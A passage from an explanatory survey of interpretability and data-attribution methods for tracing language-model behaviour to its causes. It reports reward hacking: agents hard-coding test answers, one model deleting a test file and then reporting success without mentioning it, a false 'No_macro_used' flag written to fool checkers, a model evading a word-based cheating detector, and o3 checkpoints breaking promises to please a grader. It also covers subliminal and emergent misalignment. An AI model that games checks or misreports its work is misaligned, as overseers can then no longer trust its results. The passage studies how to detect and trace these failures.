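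In these tests the property of interest was already labelled, but the main attraction of an SAE is that it might reveal a cue without labels for it. Kantamneni and colleagues found such a cue in a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts. One feature separated the two kinds with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. They checked the data and found that the ChatGPT texts ended more often in a full stop and the human texts more often in a space.

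They then showed that an ordinary probe could have led them to the same cue. When they ran the probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. An SAE may still have an advantage when a dataset contains several cues, because it can list them as separate features, while a single probe mixes them together.

### Describing activations in words

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) also compresses activations and rebuilds them, but it uses a passage of ordinary text in place of a list of feature strengths. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

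- The *activation verbalizer* receives the activations h for one token, inserted into its prompt as if they were a word, and writes a description z.
- The *activation reconstructor* reads only z and tries to rebuild h.

Training minimises the average reconstruction error,

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The share of variance recovered is

1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation vector. It is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average and 1 if it rebuilds every vector exactly.

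Plain copies of the model produce nonsense when given activations in place of a word, because they were never trained on such input. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read short texts and describe what a language model would be attending to at the end of each. They trained the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions. After this training, the two together recovered about 30–40% of the variance in the activations.

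Reinforcement learning then improved the descriptions. The verbalizer wrote several for each vector, and the reconstructor learned to rebuild the vector from them. The verbalizer received a higher reward for descriptions that led to a smaller reconstruction error, and a penalty limited how far it drifted from its starting behaviour. After this training, the NLAs recovered 60–80% of the variance.

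The reward does not require a description to be true or even readable. Without the initial training on Claude's descriptions, some runs produced garbled text that still improved reconstruction. To check for a hidden code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction worsened only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

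The descriptions contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description got the subject right but named a chronicle the text did not mention. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred over neighbouring tokens were true more often than isolated ones. Removing a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. False claims related to the subject mattered more for reconstruction than unrelated ones, which suggests that a wrong name can still help convey the right theme.

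False details did not become rarer with more training. Readers can check details about the text against the text itself, but they cannot check claims about what the model suspects or intends this way. The verbalizer is also a full language model, so it might infer something from the activations that the model under study never computed.

An intervention can provide better evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 usually ended a rhyme with "rabbit", and the description of its activations at the end of the first line already mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the description's theme from rabbits to mice, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. When they added it at sufficient strength, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and usually chose "mouse" or "house". Only about half of the attempts succeeded, and some of the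 lines were odd.

Running an NLA takes a lot of compute because it writes about 500 tokens for every token it describes. When a transcript is longer than about ten thousand tokens, investigators have to choose which parts to examine.

### An English prompt and a Russian answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs in Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a distressed user wrote entirely in English and the model replied in Russian. It still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced the word "vodka" in the message, which had seemed the likely cue, with "champagne".

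The NLA descriptions fitted this result. They mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared and repeatedly described the user as someone whose real first language was Russian. The researchers then counted mentions of languages in the descriptions for five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. Mentions of the language of the eventual answer appeared well before the answer began, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero.

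The model may have learned to look so persistently for a user's "real" language because doing so helped it predict responses during training. The researchers therefore suspected a fault in the fine-tuning data. Somebody might have translated foreign prompts into English but left the responses in the original language, so a model could best predict the response by guessing that language from small traces in the English. The researchers searched the training data and found such pairs.

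The descriptions did not identify which traces the model used, and retraining without the faulty pairs would directly test whether they caused the behaviour. Still, inspecting the activations gave researchers an idea of what to look for in the data, and the data then provided evidence that did not depend on the NLA. Once someone has that idea, a simple program can search the data by comparing the language of each prompt with that of its response.

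It is less clear whether anyone needed the activations to think of this explanation. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave two older Claude models a short account of the behaviour, without its cause, and asked for five possible explanations. The faulty translations were among the first three guesses in all ten attempts by Opus 4.1 and in six of ten by Opus 4.5. For three other behaviours that the NLA study had explained, the study's explanation was among the first three guesses in at least eight of ten attempts. The people who wrote the accounts knew the answers, which may have influenced the wording. A list of guesses also does not show which one is right, and the early references to Russian gave the researchers a reason to investigate the translations.

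### Testing whether descriptions predict behaviour

Three of the four researchers on Karvonen and colleagues' team had also worked on NLAs. They built an automated system called CHIVE to test whether such tools help to explain behaviour that nobody planted. It has four steps:

1. *Sample.* Run a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. *Screen.* Have a language model read the responses and flag unexpected behaviour.
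3. *Investigate.* Have an AI agent edit the prompt in 5–15 different ways and measure how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. *Verify.* Have a separate judge score how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained code containing a function with two parameters named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 responses, it wrongly stated that the function returned values from 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in one of 30 responses. The names were an unintended cue, which the system found without access to training data or activations. A full investigation cost one to two dollars.

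Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into a prediction task. An AI agent reads the conversation and a proposed edit, and estimates the probability that the edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurs. The correct answer is yes if the measured change was at least 50 percentage points and no if it was at most 15. Some agents could also consult an NLA, an SAE with labelled features, or an *activation oracle* (a language model trained to answer questions about activations). The table gives the AUC on 1,294 edits for Gemma, with three models as the agent.

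| Agent's information | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any agent's predictions, and two made Gemini's clearly worse. The result was the same for a second model under study and with more tool calls.

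The tools usually picked up both the cue and the behaviour, but this does not show that one caused the other. To explain the code, Gemma has to represent the names "max" and "min" and the range it is about to state, whether or not the names affect the mistake. Of the 479 edits that changed the behaviour, only 3 came with an NLA description that explicitly linked the cue to the behaviour.

Vaguer hints were more common, appearing for 47% of the edits that changed the behaviour and 30% of those that did not. If the two kinds of edit are equally frequent, a hint raises the probability that the edit matters from 50% to about 61%. Most of this small gain came from information the agent could already infer from the conversation.

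Some NLA descriptions were misleading. A user asked Gemma about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch without naming a channel, and the model looked up a channel called "xqc". It had copied this name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing the default removed the behaviour. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the NLA descriptions at that point were about famous streamers. The agent therefore concluded that the default did not matter, although it had slightly favoured the right answer when it saw only the conversation.

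In the test, agents could read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment they had to predict. The results are therefore not evidence against SHIFT or path patching, which alter the network and measure the effect.

Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons why the result may not carry over to audits of new models. Most of the behaviours in CHIVE were simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story. Models may have more distinct representations of elaborate behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader. Auditors can also focus on unusually specific or surprising descriptions, while CHIVE measures the average case. Finally, auditors often want to know what a model believed, such as whether it was being tested, in cases where no clean edit to the prompt could settle the question.

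The same kinds of tools have helped in audits of models that researchers trained to have a hidden behaviour. Such training can leave a concept in the activations that appears nowhere in the prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. In CHIVE, by contrast, the cause was usually an ordinary part of the prompt. The Russian answers resemble the trained-in cases because the descriptions mentioned a language that the user had not.

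Claims about what a model believed often imply claims about what caused its behavior. If an auditor reports that a model bypassed a permission check because it thought this was legitimate, the finding is reassuring only if the model would have respected the check had it thought otherwise. Karvonen and colleagues therefore consider causal claims based on these tools only suggestive, and recommend testing them by changing the prompt or the activations where possible. They also note that most published audits do not report what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone, which makes it hard to tell how much the tools added.

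## Reward hacking: reading reward signals, transcripts and activations

*Reward hacking* means earning a high score from a reward signal without doing what its makers wanted it to measure. A coding model does this when it deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug. Tracing such behaviour to its training data is harder than with labelled images or preference pairs, because in reinforcement learning the model generates its own examples during training, and these change as it learns. Before training, developers have only the tasks and the *graders* (the programs or models that score responses). To reconstruct what the model learned from, an investigator needs responses sampled at different stages of training, with the score each reward signal gave them.

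Even a tiny preference in a grader can matter. A widely used training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples several responses to the same task and converts their rewards r into *advantages*:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose eight responses are equally good, but the grader gives 0.72 to the two that mention a goblin and 0.70 to the other six. Subtracting the mean (0.705) and dividing by the standard deviation (about 0.0087) gives the goblin responses an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. A gap of 2 points instead of 0.02 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale.

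### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced a real habit of this kind. After users complained in November 2025 that the newly launched GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, OpenAI checked its responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked the team to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% after the launch and "gremlin" 52%, but the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

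The words became much more common with GPT-5.4, so OpenAI looked at where they occurred. The optional "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so mentions per response were about 78 times as high with the setting as without it. The setting's instructions asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference. But mentions also seemed to increase from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying them.

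The company used its coding agent, Codex, to compare responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that did not. The reward signal for encouraging the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, it tended to give higher scores to the responses with these words.

Comparing responses to the same task rules out the possibility that the words were just more common in tasks with higher scores. But it doesn't isolate the words' effect on the score, because a response that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and this reward was meant to favour playfulness. A counterfactual test would replace "goblin" with an ordinary word in the same response and score it again. OpenAI doesn't report such a test or the size of the difference in scores.

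The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet mentions of the words rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without those instructions. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred. Another reward that favoured the words in both conditions would have produced a parallel rise too, although the audit did not point to one.

The habit could also spread through later training, because developers reuse a model's responses as fine-tuning examples. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". It later identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

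OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training when the company found the cause. Although it never had the Nerdy setting, it mentioned goblins and gremlins even more often than GPT-5.4. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex telling the model to avoid the subject. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice and allowed mentions of such creatures only when they were clearly relevant.

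OpenAI's account does not mention examining weights or activations. Word counts and reward records were enough to identify a likely cause, though only retraining without the Nerdy reward would show how much of the habit that reward produced. The search also depended on people noticing the word first. In principle, a developer could run the same comparison on every word in the responses sampled during training, correcting for the number of tests as Gardner and colleagues did. This might have revealed the goblin habit before GPT-5.5 began training, but it would miss habits that are not tied to any single word.

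### Faulty tests and visible cheating

Checking graders before training can reveal opportunities for reward hacking. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard programming problems in folders where the agents could read and edit the tests. Nine problems had faulty tests, which rejected some correct answers or broke the problem's own rules. On these nine, the agents hard-coded answers to the tests in 9 of 27 attempts, compared with 4 of 435 attempts on the other problems. Auditing the tests would have shown on which problems to expect cheating, but not which agent would cheat.

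Gabor and colleagues also compared ways of detecting the cheating afterwards. They kept some tests hidden from the agents, since a program with hard-coded answers should pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. This check flagged some genuine attempts that had overlooked a special case. It also missed three programs that passed every test without solving the general problem. Some hard-coded programs failed even the visible tests, so checking only the programs that passed those tests would miss them.

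Language models that read the problem and the final program did better. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-4.1 made no errors and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. On the nine problems with faulty tests, each model raised two false alarms and missed two cases of cheating. These results are based on only 12 confirmed cases among 308 programs. People mainly reviewed programs that an automatic check had flagged, so the figures probably leave out any cheating that every check missed.

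More subtle cheating is much harder to detect from a transcript. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, had Claude Opus 4.5 write long coding sessions, some with an assistant that cheated inconspicuously, for example by raising a time limit instead of speeding up the code. Software engineers checked the sessions, leaving 268 with cheating and 249 without. The best judge, GPT-5.2, had an average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 45% when it read one session at a time and 63% when it compared several. Random guessing would score about 50%, so judging sessions one at a time was of little use. Comparison had also helped OpenAI find the reward behind the goblins.

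### Detecting cheating from activations

A model's activations are available while it is generating a response, so a detector that reads them could flag reward hacking before the response is finished. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned two versions of each of three small language models, one on ordinary instructions and one on examples of reward hacking. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations, then trained linear classifiers to tell the two versions apart. On further versions trained on mixtures of the two datasets, the detector's F1 score against GPT-4o's judgements ranged from 0.76 to 0.95.

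The labels in this experiment record only which version wrote a text, not whether it contains reward hacking. So the detector could rely on any difference between the two versions, such as tone or subject, much as a pneumonia network can rely on signs of which hospital an X-ray came from. An F1 score also doesn't show how often the detector wrongly flags an honest response.

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems. They collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to solve programming problems. They instructed the model to pass the tests "by any means necessary". The model could edit the tests in one setting but only read them in the other. GPT-5.4 labelled most of the attempts individually, based on the files and test results. Human auditors checked 305 attempts and agreed with 97.0% of the labels.

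The main activation detector scores each token using activations from two layers, then averages the eight highest scores. The table shows the share of shortcuts each detector caught when its threshold was set to give false alarms on 1% of honest attempts. The last column covers only attempts that passed the visible tests.

| Detector | All attempts | Editable tests | Read-only tests, passed |
|---|---|---|---|
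| Qwen3-8B asked to judge the final files | 68.4% | 6.2% | 99.2% |
| 22 simple features of the final files | 74.6% | 93.4% | 87.8% |
| Activations | 92.0% | 70.9% | 100% |
| Activations and file features combined | 99.3% | 98.2% | 100% |

Activations did better than the file features overall, but missed 29% of the shortcuts when the model could edit the tests. Changes to a test file are easy to count, so simple features worked better there. The comparison with Qwen3-8B as a judge is less informative because Qwen3-8B wasn't trained for the task, and a stronger model would probably do better. GPT-5.4 produced most of the labels by reading the same files, so a capable reader can identify nearly every shortcut in the table without the activations. The experiment doesn't test whether activations reveal cheating that leaves no visible trace.

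The main practical advantages of reading activations are that it is fast and can detect shortcuts before the model finishes responding. It took about 3 milliseconds and no extra tokens. Halfway through the model's last response, the detector could already distinguish shortcuts from honest attempts at the same problem with an AUC of 0.917.

Because the instructions practically encouraged cheating, Jiang and colleagues also tried more neutral ones. With these and read-only tests, the model took a shortcut in only 37 of 4,000 attempts. The activation detector, with its threshold unchanged, flagged 27 of those 37 and about 0.1% of the honest attempts. When the model could edit the tests, it still took shortcuts in 19.5% of attempts under neutral instructions.

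A detector trained only on successful cheating learned success as an unintended cue, because its training data counted failed attempts to tamper with the tests as honest. When the tests were editable, this detector had an AUC of 0.44 for shortcuts in general, which is worse than guessing. A detector trained on the same number of examples, but with failed attempts also labelled as shortcuts, reached 0.94.

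A detector's score can also be used in the reward. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO to pass the tests, and 82–91% of its passing solutions cheated. Subtracting a large penalty based on the activation detector's score reduced this to 1–5%, while a small penalty had little effect. A penalty based on word counts worked at first, but by step 240 the model had largely stopped writing comments in its shortcuts. The word-based detector then missed these shortcuts, and cheating rose again to 46% of passing solutions. The model did not evade a penalty based on the 22 file features in the same number of steps, so not all text-based detectors failed this way.

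### A forbidden macro and a deleted test

The detectors above look for cheating but do not explain why a model cheated. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a training task that prohibited macros, Python and scripts. The model used a macro anyway. At the top of the script, it set a variable called No_macro_used to True, although the script never used the variable.

The transcript shows that the model broke the rule and added a false statement, but not why it added the statement. The statement might have been a trick to fool an automatic checker, or a careless label left over from an earlier plan. The model wrote nothing about grading, so Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder to describe the activations at the variable. One description called it a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics", and others mentioned what a grader probably checks.

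In another task, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a sixth test, and the model deleted that test's file, writing that "removing a file is different" from modifying one. It then reported success without mentioning the deletion. Descriptions of about 10% of the tokens referred to grading, including a worry about a penalty for deleting tests. Anthropic's sparse autoencoder had a feature for knowingly breaking rules, which was active during the deletion, but no feature for awareness of a grader. The company attributes the missing feature to the autoencoder's limits and trusts the descriptions because there were so many.

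Repetition is weaker evidence in the second case than in the first. The instructions for the deleted test mentioned that most of the reward came from passing the failing tests, so we would expect the activations to represent grading whether or not it affected the decision. Anthropic did not test whether awareness of a grader changed the model's behavior in either case. Caution is also warranted because Karvonen and colleagues found that such descriptions did not help predict the effects of edits.

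The reward scores pointed to a likely cause of the goblin habit in training, and finding it did not require knowing what the model represented as it wrote the word. The descriptions of the macro, by contrast, suggest a purpose for the false variable but not which rewards taught the model to write it. An investigator could look for those rewards by comparing the scores of responses to the same task with and without such statements, as OpenAI did for creature words.

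*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) uses separate probes for three things a model might represent before it cheats: whether a solution is correct, whether it will pass the grader, and how to exploit the difference. Each checkpoint reads the same fixed solutions, so a change in a probe's score reflects a change in the model rather than in what it wrote. This can show when a model begins to distinguish correct solutions from ones that only pass the grader, but a model that makes this distinction does not necessarily use it to choose an action.

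### Changing the reward the model expects

To test whether a belief about reward affects behaviour, researchers have to change the belief and see whether the behaviour changes. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a deliberately minimal setting in which researchers can vary one detail at a time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it with Claude Opus 4.6. The user asks for a random odd number between 0 and 100, while a line in the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) sets a reward of 0.2 for even numbers and nothing for odd ones.

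The model always gave an odd number without that line. When the line was included, the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. This counterfactual test shows that the line caused the change, but not why, because the model might have treated the line as an instruction from the developer instead of pursuing the reward.

According to descriptions of the model's activations, even numbers earned a reward and the situation might be an alignment test. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in these descriptions. They then used the edit to alter the activations, as they had with the rhyme about a rabbit, but only at the end of the reward line. The model answered with odd numbers more often than it did after a random change, and every answer was still a number.

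This is stronger evidence than the descriptions alone. In the rhyme, the edit might have just made the word "mouse" more likely. Here the edit changed only the consequence of giving an even number, which suggests that the answer depended on how the model represented the reward. However, the model's behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the experiment does not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface, so it shows that such a dependence can occur but not that it is common.

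If a model suspects it is being tested, its response to a reward stated in the prompt may not reflect how it usually behaves. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs through fine-tuning (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They trained one copy of a model on invented documents saying that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents saying the reverse. Both copies were then given a coding task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If the model follows the grader, the first copy should break the promise more often than the second. If it follows the leadership, the second copy should break it more often.

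They applied this to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. OpenAI has also reported that written reasoning about grading and oversight increased during o3's reinforcement learning. Comparing the checkpoints links the tendency to this stage of training, but not to any particular task or reward.

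The results also show how much a transcript can leave out. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took the action the grader favoured in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, a model took that action without writing about the grader.

Fine-tuning on invented documents changes more than one belief. Both copies of the early checkpoint broke the promise less often than the original, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in general, so the difference between the copies' rates is more informative than either rate alone. The method also cannot distinguish a model that pursues the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid being modified, because both would respond to the documents the same way.

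## Training data that look harmless, and searching them with a model's own activations

OpenAI could search for the word "goblin", but some training data change a model's behaviour even though a reader would find nothing suspicious in them. This is the strongest objection to inspecting the data alone.

### A love of cats in lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave the name *subliminal learning* to an effect in which a language model picks up a trait from another model's output, although that output has nothing to do with the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in four steps:

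1. Give one model, the teacher, a system prompt saying that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune another model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the prompt about cats.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

For several animals, the student named the teacher's favourite much more often than before. Nothing in a list such as "412, 533, 654" refers to an animal. Someone who also had lists from the same teacher without the prompt might find a difference in the digits, but it would not point to cats.

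Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passed to the student only when both models started from the same model. A likely reason is that the prompt slightly changes which digits the teacher produces, and training a copy of the same network to reproduce those changes also moves it towards the trait. A network with different weights could learn to reproduce them without moving towards the trait. A shared starting model may not always be necessary, since Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, cite later work in which such traits also passed between different models.

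Wang and colleagues tested ordinary screening on datasets of this kind, which favoured pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the UK. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o flagged anything, partly because people and language models had already filtered out anything related to the favoured subject. Fine-tuning on the Reagan data still had a large effect. Qwen3-14B named him as its favourite leader in 98.4% of answers afterwards, compared with 9.4% before.

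Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. They fine-tuned with *LoRA*, a method that leaves the original weights W₀ of a layer unchanged and trains only a correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

B and A are narrow matrices, and the dimension they share, the rank r, limits how complicated the correction can be. α sets the correction's size. The preference for cats was strongest at rank 8, and the preference for eagles at rank 64. Both weakened at higher ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. These results come from small open models. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI has not published how its fine-tuning service works, so the explanation may not apply to those models.

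This fragility also makes the trait easy for an auditor to miss in tests. One student, fine-tuned under Qwen's default system prompt, mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under that prompt, 19.9% under a prompt that called the model ChatGPT, and 12.9% with no system prompt. The model's internals reflected this dependence on the prompt. For cats and eagles, switching off the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt removed most of the effect. But Nief and colleagues knew which trait to measure, so they did not test whether inspecting the network could have discovered it.

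### A visible fault with an unexpected effect

In *emergent misalignment*, a reader can see what is wrong with the training data but would not expect the effect to spread so far. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises the original finding by Betley and colleagues (2025) that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful or hostile answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and social views. Later studies produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

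A security reviewer could find the flaws in the code and would reasonably predict that a model trained on it would write bad code. The wider misalignment depends on the model as well as the data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on the test questions, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, helped predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

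The wider effect also doesn't always appear. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on insecure code, the share of unsafe answers to attack prompts rose from 40.8% to 45.4%. Fine-tuning on secure code raised it to 47.9%, so the flaws in the code can't explain the increase.

### Scoring examples by a concept direction

Since the same data can affect one model and not another, it makes sense to examine them with the model that will learn from them. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) did this with *persona vectors*, which are concept directions for character traits such as evil or sycophancy. For a prompt x with training response y, their *projection difference* is

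v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)],

where v is the persona vector, a stands for the activations at a chosen layer, and y′ is the response the model would give before training. A high score means that the training response expresses the trait more strongly than the model's own response does.

Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8), the training response has activations (3, 2) and the model's own response has (1, 1). The difference is (2, 1), so the score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. If the model's own response also had activations (3, 2), the score would be 0, because the example would not move the model along v. A quicker version, the *vector filter*, leaves out the model's own response, y′, and scores the example as v · a(x, y). It gives 3.4 in both cases, so it can flag examples that would teach the model nothing new.

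Either way, someone has to name the trait before fitting v. But the reader no longer has to recognise the trait in each example, and the score can rank hundreds of thousands of examples.

### Influence on a concept instead of an answer

A projection measures what is in an example, not what training on it would do to the weights. Influence functions estimate the effect of training, but usually on one particular answer, which is partly why their top-ranked passages so often share its wording. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, keep the influence function, −∇φᵀH⁻¹∇L(z), and change its target φ. They choose φ = v · a(x), the strength of a concept in the activations for a test input x, which gives

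I(z, v) = −∇(v · a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The direction v can come from a linear probe, a persona vector or an SAE feature. Projection follows from this formula by simplification:

1. Let J(x) be the matrix that describes how the activations for x change when the weights change. By the chain rule, ∇(v · a(x)) = J(x)ᵀv.
2. The part of ∇L(z) that matters here is J(z)ᵀg, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. The influence is therefore −vᵀJ(x)H⁻¹J(z)ᵀg.
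3. Replace H with the identity matrix, which ignores the curvature of the loss.
4. Replace J(x)J(z)ᵀ with the identity as well. This assumes that a weight update moves the activations for the test input just as it moves those for the training example.
5. What remains is −v · g. The vector −g is the direction in which the activations would have to move to make the training response more likely. Approximate it by the step from the model's own response to the training response, a(x, y) − a(x, y′).

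The result is the projection difference, up to a scale factor. Kowal and colleagues call it a first-order approximation because it drops the second derivatives in H. The last two replacements are also rough, and the derivation doesn't bound their error, so only experiments can show how much they reduce accuracy.

For these experiments, Kowal and colleagues used four datasets that can cause emergent misalignment: extreme opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice and mathematics solutions with mistakes. Half of the examples in each were harmless. They ranked the examples with each method, removed the highest-ranked ones and retrained the model. They then used a language model to rate how "evil" the retrained model's answers were, from 0 to 100. They also trained on only the highest-ranked examples.

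Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets, and removing its highest-ranked examples clearly lowered the score. Training on only the top 10–20% often produced a more "evil" model than training on everything. For insecure code, the score was about 1 with the full dataset and about ten times as high with the selected part.

Projection did well on the opinions and the medical advice, where the text itself is harmful. It did much worse on the mathematics mistakes, and the vector filter sometimes failed there completely. A wrong sum does not read as evil, so the activations it produces may hardly point along v, even if training on many such sums would push the model in that direction. In all four datasets, the fault was less hidden than in the lists of numbers.

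The advantage of projection is speed. The table gives the time to score 1,000 examples.

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |

The last two figures exclude the computation needed to approximate H⁻¹, which is considerable for a large model. At these rates, 260,000 examples would take about 4 hours with the vector filter and 85 hours with Concept Influence.

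The quick vector filter was good enough on ordinary data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations, 2–3% of them toxic. Training on all of it raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8. Even 2.3 is low on a 100-point scale, though, so there was little harm to remove.

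Kowal and colleagues also used an SAE to group the influential examples by topic, which helps describe what the examples have in common. In one case, a model fine-tuned on extreme opinions answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon, and also mentioned identity checks and privacy. The ordinary influence function ranked groups about legal terms, tax relief and cooking highest. Concept Influence, aimed at the "evil" direction, gave high ranks to groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. This is a single example, and the topics would be expected to fit the direction because the researchers chose it.

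### Tracing an attention head to its training data

An influence function can also target a component of the network. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) targets *induction heads*, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern by making "B" more likely after "A B … A". In its version of the formula, φ measures how well an induction head does this, and the gradients and H cover only that head's weights.

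They tested the scores by retraining small Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights during the period in which these heads develop. Deleting the most influential examples, at most 10% of the total, made the heads appear later, and duplicating those examples made the heads appear sooner. Deleting or duplicating random examples had no such effect. The influential examples were highly repetitive and included XML code, LaTeX and one text that only repeated the string "Aczg".

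A reader would probably not have guessed that the last text was useful for training, but it was not essential. The heads eventually reached similar strength without the influential examples, and they kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the training data in that period. When many examples support a behaviour, deleting the top-ranked ones may only delay it.

The method requires an investigator to choose the component in advance. The investigator could start from a head that carries an unintended cue, such as those that Eshuijs and colleagues found for actors' names, and look for the texts that produced it. Chen and colleagues instead tested the method on heads with a general function.

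### Simulating the effect of a dataset

Wang and colleagues try to predict what a whole dataset will do without training on it, a task they call *Data2Behavior*. They run the untrained model on the n training examples, take the activations h at the last token of each, and average them:

h̄ = (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ.

They then ask the model test questions, such as which animal is its favourite, and add αh̄ to its activations while it answers. If the answers shift towards pandas, they predict that training on the data would cause the same shift. The table gives the share of Qwen3-14B's answers that named the favoured subject.

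| Favoured subject | Before training | After training | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |

The method correctly predicted the direction of the change in three cases, though it greatly underestimated the size of the change for Reagan. For New York City, it predicted a small rise, but mentions fell sharply after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also reduced mentions of New York, to 0.8%, which means that much of the drop was unrelated to the hidden preference.

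These results still matter because ordinary screening had found nothing in the same data. Wang and colleagues also directly compared the activations for biased and ordinary data. The biased data made "New York City" a more likely continuation, and the difference grew towards the end of each example. The activations therefore contained some evidence of the preference that was not apparent from the text.

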